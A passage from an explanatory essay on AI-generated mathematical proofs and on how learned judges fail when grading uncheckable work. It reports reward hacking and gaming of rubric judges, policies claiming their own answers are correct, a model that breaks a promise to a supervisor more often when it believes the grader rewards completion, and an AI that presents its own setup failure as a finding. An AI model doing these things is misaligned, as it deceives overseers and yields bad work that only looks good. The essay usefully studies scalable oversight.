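Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that Ravi Vakil, a mathematician at Stanford, posted another proof of the hypothesis on the same day, a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Vakil had planned to wait another year before posting it, and the number theorist Brian Conrad had already been reading it for months. About eight hours after the post, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models.

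Alpöge's proof does not help settle whether Masullo's is right. A certificate for the theorem shows that Masullo's conclusion is true, but the argument for it could still be flawed. The reported problems also need checking, since model judges sometimes object to sound steps or put the error in the wrong place. Mathematicians will have to examine each objection or translate the disputed steps faithfully into Lean.

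Within about a day, volunteers could endorse 17 million lines that nobody had read, while a specialist had spent months on 940 pages without settling whether they were correct.

### Whether a certificate is enough

Some mathematicians value proof mainly for its reliability. Hales, who led the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, writes that mathematics matters for its consistency and its unparalleled reliability in support of science. By this standard, the Riemann certificate is a major success. Thousands of published results assume the hypothesis, and those that need only the version Alpöge proved now hold without that assumption. Nobody has to understand the proof to use it this way. Volunteers have already combined it with an existing Lean development to prove Robin's inequality, which bounds the sum of a number's divisors. The checker, comparator, accepted the combined proof.

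Others think that people who prove theorems also owe an explanation. In *This is normal bad work*, Huiberts (2026) argues that they should at least say what they did, which steps are new and which are well known. Huiberts criticizes OpenAI's October papers for failing to credit ideas properly and for splitting results across many files. A September declaration initiated by 25 Fields medalists, which Bastounis and colleagues quote, calls solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Its signatories fear that pursuing the proxy too hard will damage that understanding, much as developers fear that optimizing a proxy in reinforcement learning will damage the real goal.

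Some people who build formal libraries partly share this concern. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large formalization effort but warn that a rushed one could do lasting damage.

The mathematician Terence Tao made a more specific prediction on Mastodon five days before OpenAI's announcement (Tao, 2026). He wrote that the Navier–Stokes problem has little direct physical use because engineers already know how well their simulations work. He said the problem's value lay in the methods a solution would produce, and that a mostly AI-generated solution could spoil the problem as a source of further advances.

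The proofs have had different histories since then. Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) orders three new AI-assisted results by how well mathematicians had "digested" them, with the Riemann proof last. The table also includes the two earlier Lean proofs. For Fermat's Last Theorem, Xena's *FLT* (2026) identifies the written source that Anthropic's model followed.

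| Result | Written argument | Lean proof |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Follows a published exposition from 1995 | 13 million lines |
| Breakdown in the Euler equations, no outside force | Readable paper | Yes |
| Breakdown in the Navier–Stokes equations, no outside force | Strategy broadly clear, but the paper needs more work | Yes |
| Breakdown in the Navier–Stokes equations, with a smooth force | Paper of more than 120 pages, with some estimates that differ from the Lean code | Yes |
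| Riemann hypothesis, including Dirichlet L-functions | Four-page note; the 250,000-page draft is unpublished | 17 million lines |

AI-generated proofs need not be opaque. The unforced Navier–Stokes proof, for example, follows a plan that specialists already expected to work: compute an approximate solution numerically, then prove that an exact one lies nearby.

The lack of an explanation is most clearly a practical problem when mathematicians want to extend the certified theorem. The name "Generalized Riemann Hypothesis" often covers many more functions than the Dirichlet L-functions in Alpöge's proof. To extend the result to those functions, mathematicians have to know which steps depend on special properties of Dirichlet L-functions, and the certificate alone doesn't show this. The information is in the code, but extracting it is a research project in its own right. According to Torres,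 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects it to take years.

Alpöge plans a proper write-up and expects the argument to become much simpler. As with the Navier–Stokes paper, readers will then have to ask whether the text is correct, because a valid Lean proof does not guarantee that the accompanying text is. At a rate of one mistake per thousand pages, the unpublished draft would contain about 250 mistakes. None of them would cast doubt on the Riemann hypothesis, but each could mislead someone trying to use the method elsewhere.

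## Grading work for which no checker exists

Most of the work people want from AI has no equivalent of Lean. No program can certify that medical advice is sound or that a research plan is worth pursuing, so a person or a learned judge has to grade it. The mathematical cases give reasons to worry about learned judges. A judge's accuracy on ordinary responses poorly predicted its reliability as a training reward, and policies learned exploits that worked on many problems. Researchers could discover this because they had reference answers, expert graders or Lean to compare the judge with. Outside mathematics, they usually have to create their own reference for comparison, often using a stronger judge.

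### The rise and fall of the true score

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how much a policy could be trained against a reward model before the reward model's score became misleading. Human grading would have cost too much, so the OpenAI researchers used the score of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true score. They had this model label 100,000 pairs of responses to everyday written instructions, trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the labels, and trained policies on the smaller models' scores. They could compute both scores for any output, so they could see when the two diverged.

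The smaller model's score kept rising during training, while the true score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimization. They related it to the policy's distance from its starting point, which they measured with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each output, one takes the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the trained policy and its probability under the original policy. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms over the trained policy's outputs. If d is its square root, the true score R in reinforcement learning follows

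$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d),$$

where R is 0 at the start, and α and β depend on the reward model. The derivative, α − β − β ln d, is zero at d* = e^(α/β − 1), where the true score peaks at βd*. The score is back to 0 at about 2.7 times that distance.

The table uses invented values, α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, and an assumed rise of 0.5 in the judge's own score for each unit of distance.

| Distance d | KL divergence | Judge's score | True score |
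|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.0 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 16 | 2.0 | 0.89 |
| 8 | 64 | 4.0 | 0.67 |
| 12 | 144 | 6.0 | 0.04 |
| 16 | 256 | 8.0 | −0.87 |

The true score peaks at about 0.90, near d = 4.5. Between d = 4 and d = 12, the policy loses almost all its gains, while the judge's score triples. A developer who couldn't see the last column would think this was the most successful part of the run.

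Larger reward models mainly lowered β. In the example, lowering β from 0.2 to 0.16 moves the peak from d = 4.5 to d = 8.4 and raises it from 0.90 to 1.34, so a modestly better judge allows much more useful training, though there is still a peak. A larger policy hardly changed where the peak fell. Penalizing the policy for moving away from its starting point had about the same effect as stopping early.

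When the policy stays fixed and the judge picks the best of n responses, the formula becomes d(α − βd). Gao and colleagues chose this form using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Cobbe and colleagues noticed the same effect in 2021 when their verifier chose among too many solutions.

The fall in the true score also suggests that the judge's errors are not just independent, normally distributed noise. Gao and colleagues show that with such noise, the true score would rise whenever the judge's score did, only more slowly. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore splits a judge's score into the true reward, a bias and random noise, and defines reward hacking as training that raises the bias. Rad and colleagues make a similar distinction in their analysis of GRPO, where random errors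 slowed learning without reversing it.

Later work supports the shape of the curve better than the exact formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a policy directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model. The formula fitted the policies' win rates, as judged by GPT-4, but a quadratic curve in d fitted about as well. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the amount of preference data, so their work gives no rule for how many human labels a longer training run would need.

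### Training on written rubrics

Developers now often replace a single overall score with a rubric, a list of criteria written for one prompt. A criterion might be that the answer names the most likely diagnosis. A model judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy this way on medical and scientific questions. The training judge was either the cheap GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. For comparison, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers with the same rubrics. Every 25 steps, the researchers counted how many of the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit were rejected by all three panel members.

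| | GPT-4o-mini as judge | GPT-OSS-120B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| New credits that the panel rejected, medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| New credits that the panel rejected, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| Change in overall quality, judged without the rubric, medicine | −2.26 | −0.95 |
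| Change in overall quality, judged without the rubric, science | −1.65 | −0.31 |

The share of rejected credits would be above zero even if the policy never changed, because a judge that errs at random will keep crediting a few new criteria by mistake. The rise in that share with GPT-4o-mini as the judge is better evidence of exploitation. Scores on HealthBench, an external set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, are further evidence. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end.

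The judges made three common types of mistake. They gave credit for a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part, treated something the answer merely implied as stated, or accepted a related topic in place of the specific claim. GPT-OSS-120B made about a seventh as many mistakes as GPT-4o-mini, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions. If models in general misread rubrics this way, the panel probably makes some of the same mistakes, and the rejected share understates the problem.

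### When the judge applies the rubric correctly

A better judge did not solve the problem shown in the last two rows of the table. On medical questions, the panel of three models preferred the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B to the original on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it did not. After training, completeness had improved by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale, but factual correctness had fallen by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

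The rubrics' weighting may explain this. About 90% of the weight was on criteria that require something to be present, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Less than 9% was on criteria that check whether a statement is true or that forbid something. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, nine that require particular content and one that requires the answer to contain no false statement. An accurate answer that covers five of the nine topics scores 0.6. A long answer that covers all nine but gets a dosage wrong scores 0.9, although it could harm a patient.

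A judge that correctly applies such a rubric is like Lean proving a theorem that leaves out part of the intended problem. Its verdict is correct for the text it covers, and a stronger judge would confirm it. Proof graders avoid this failure because they do not simply add up the good parts. DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier, for example, gives 0 to a proof with one fatal error, however many sound steps the proof contains.

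Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once, and their evidence about the rubrics is correlational. The judges without a rubric were also models and may simply have disliked long answers. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) makes these objections less likely to explain the whole result. It reports three runs of rubric training for clinical consultations, after which two judges without the rubric compared the trained model's answers with the untrained model's. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in about two thirds of the pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in nearly all. A judge from the same family as the training judge found a smaller decline. This family's judge passed answers that DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed on about a quarter of the physicians' criteria before training and on nearly half afterward.

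Some policies also learned to claim that their own work was correct, as DeepSeek's proof generator had. *OPD Before RL* (2026) found that a judge could give responses high scores because they claimed to be correct, and regraded them with an instruction to ignore such claims. At one checkpoint, every response received full marks in 41.2% of the groups of eight. GRPO can learn from such a group only through other parts of the reward, such as a small length penalty.

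Developers can watch for these problems during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades the policy every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family, on questions unlike those used in training. If one judge is consistently more generous, the gap between their scores stays constant, so a widening gap suggests that the policy is learning to please the training judge. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026) examines scores on the separate dimensions of a rubric, which can diverge while the total rises, and reports that combining them differently reduces reward hacking on chat, science and medical tasks.

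Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a test that needs no second judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric, and the researchers calculate the probability that the same policy assigns to those answers without it. This probability rises as the policy learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the probability stopped rising within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the judge's own score kept rising almost to the end. But the test measures progress toward the rubric, so it cannot detect an incomplete rubric. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the probability rose until the last checkpoint, yet the judges without the rubric still preferred the untrained policy.

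### Models that side with the grader

A policy can pick up habits that happen to score well without representing its grader at all, or it may learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. The two are hard to tell apart, and when the grader rewards what the developer wants, both are hard to distinguish from good behavior. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated them by changing what a model believed about its grader. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used four checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, which was aimed at capabilities and included no safety training.

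They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one set, the automatic grader preferred one style of Python code and users preferred the alternative; in the other, the preferences were reversed. None of the documents described a model acting on these preferences. If a copy then wrote code in the grader's preferred style, as described in its documents, it was following the grader's preference over the users'. The preferences had to be opposed because a model that learned only about the grader's taste might reasonably assume that users shared it.

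Let p be the share of responses with a certain feature when the grader is said to favor it, and q the share when the grader is said to oppose it. The researchers measured the gap in log-odds,

$$\Delta=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}-\ln\frac{q}{1-q},$$

with a small correction for shares of 0% or 100%. This scale still registers changes when a feature is already very common or very rare. They repeated the measurement for three features of coding style and for every pairing of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, European Union law. Across 14 coding evaluations, the average gap in favor of the grader grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones. Gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, so the later model had not simply become more responsive to any authority.

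Coding style is harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, but it could finish its task only by breaking that promise. One set of documents claimed that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other set claimed the reverse. The last column is calculated from the rounded percentages.

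| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint had already broken the promise about as often before it read the documents, so they did not teach it to deceive. Most of the change came from the belief that the grader rewarded honesty. This could somewhat reassure a developer, because the model behaved well when it expected a reward for doing so. But its honesty would then depend on what it believed about the grader, and might disappear in work that nobody grades.

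Two more models came from Redwood Research, a safety organization that had trained them to cheat on unit tests. On one feature of coding style, the cheating version of GPT-OSS-120B shifted toward the grader by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. For Kimi K2.5 the increase was smaller, from 2 points to 15.

The main result comes from a single training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and the increase was weak or uncertain on some of them. Fine-tuning on documents may change more than the intended belief, and the models did not always recall the documents when needed. The researchers also had to adjust their method many times before it worked reliably, so finding nothing in another model would be weak evidence that the model is safe.

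The grader in these documents was an automatic code grader of the kind used for checkable tasks, not a learned judge. A developer therefore can't assume that a model trained on mechanical rewards will be indifferent to its grader. Siding with a sound checker leads to correct work, but if the same model later does work that only a learned judge can grade, siding with the grader could lead it to produce bad work that the judge scores highly.

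### Making work easier to check

Developers could also change what the judge has to read. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a strong model to solve grade-school mathematics problems in a way that a weaker model could check. A small verifier learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A "helpful" prover earned rewards for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" prover earned them for wrong ones it accepted. The researchers then trained the verifier on both kinds of solution and repeated the cycle.

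Over the training rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, and people working under time pressure became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions. A model trained only for correct answers solved more problems, but its solutions became harder to read. The improvement for human readers is encouraging because no human took part in the training.

But the game works only if the researchers know which solutions are correct, because otherwise they cannot decide which prover to reward or what the verifier should have said. For uncheckable work, they would have to train on checkable problems and hope that the clearer style carried over. Later methods for proofs also try to make the judge's task easier. Barkallah and colleagues rewrite a proof as separate modules, and DeepSeekMath-V2 rewards its generator for pointing out faults in its own proofs. DeepSeek's meta-verification, in which a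 second judge checks the first one's objections, also began with experts' scores.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two models argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge, human or machine, picks the winner. They hoped that exposing a false claim would be easier than defending it. For example, an opponent of the flawed proofs about dual graphs in QEDBENCH need only offer the two isolated points as a counterexample, which the judge can check without understanding the rest of the proof.

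Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, where the debaters could read a story and the judge could not. Debate raised the accuracy of model judges from 48% to 76% and that of human judges from 60% to 88%. Part of this gain must come from the passages that the debaters quoted, since the judges otherwise knew nothing about the story. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) also found that debate helped when the judge lacked information. The results were mixed when the judge could see everything but was a weaker model, which is more like grading a proof or a research plan.

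Debate also depends on one debater noticing the error. All five models in QEDBENCH made the same mistake about dual graphs, so a debate between any two of them might never have exposed it. A dishonest debater could also spread a flaw across an argument so long that the opponent cannot locate it, even if the opponent suspects the conclusion is false.

### Whether skill at checkable tasks carries over

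If training on checkable tasks also made models better at other work, developers would need learned judges much less. A model that learns to test its steps and discard failed approaches in mathematics might do the same when planning an experiment. Some of the most useful evidence on whether this happens comes from researchers at Epoch AI, who gave models tasks from their own jobs and graded the results by hand, to the standard they expect of employees.

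*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. An output that met them all would be good enough to hand the task over to AI. The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that needed judgment. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on response length so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A simple mechanical check would probably have passed the experiment because the code had run, even though the conclusion was worthless.

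*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in a second round in November, none of six models met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analyzing a data center. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stop at their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, and this preference is a bad sign for any training method in which the policy grades itself on open-ended tasks, as in DeepSeek-V4.

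Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that most measurements of progress toward self-improving AI use tasks with easily verified results. In their first tests, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected research papers written by AI agents. On this view, a developer who extrapolates from success in mathematics will expect too much of AI in other fields, because the fast progress in mathematics depends on a reward that those fields lack.

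The rejected papers and the failed Epoch tasks show a wide gap, but they do not yet show that it is growing. That would take repeated measurements on both kinds of task. The average score of Epoch's best model rose from 65% to 82% in about a month, if the two rounds are comparable, and Hong and colleagues had already dropped one chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try. Better models are also better judges. When GPT-OSS-120B replaced GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the loss of quality in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment shrank by more than half. The policy and its judge may therefore improve together, with people correcting the rubrics as faults appear. This improvement is not automatic, however, since OpenAI's model scored 65% in both Epoch rounds.

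None of these results isolates the effect of training on checkable tasks. Companies train their commercial models on many kinds of reward at once, so an improvement in research planning could come from human feedback or better rubrics as easily as from training on mathematics. Strengths carry over unevenly even between two checkable fields. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but 164 on its software engineering index, below Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

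To test directly whether training on checkable problems carries over to open-ended work, researchers could train two copies of one model with the same amount of computation, one only on problems with a mechanical check and the other on tasks that a judge scores with rubrics. Experts would then grade open-ended work by both copies and the original model. If training on checkable problems carries over, the first copy should beat the original on tasks unlike any it trained on. The experts would have to grade without knowing which model produced each piece of work. They also couldn't use the second copy's training rubrics, since the flaws that misled the judge could also bias the experts toward that copy.
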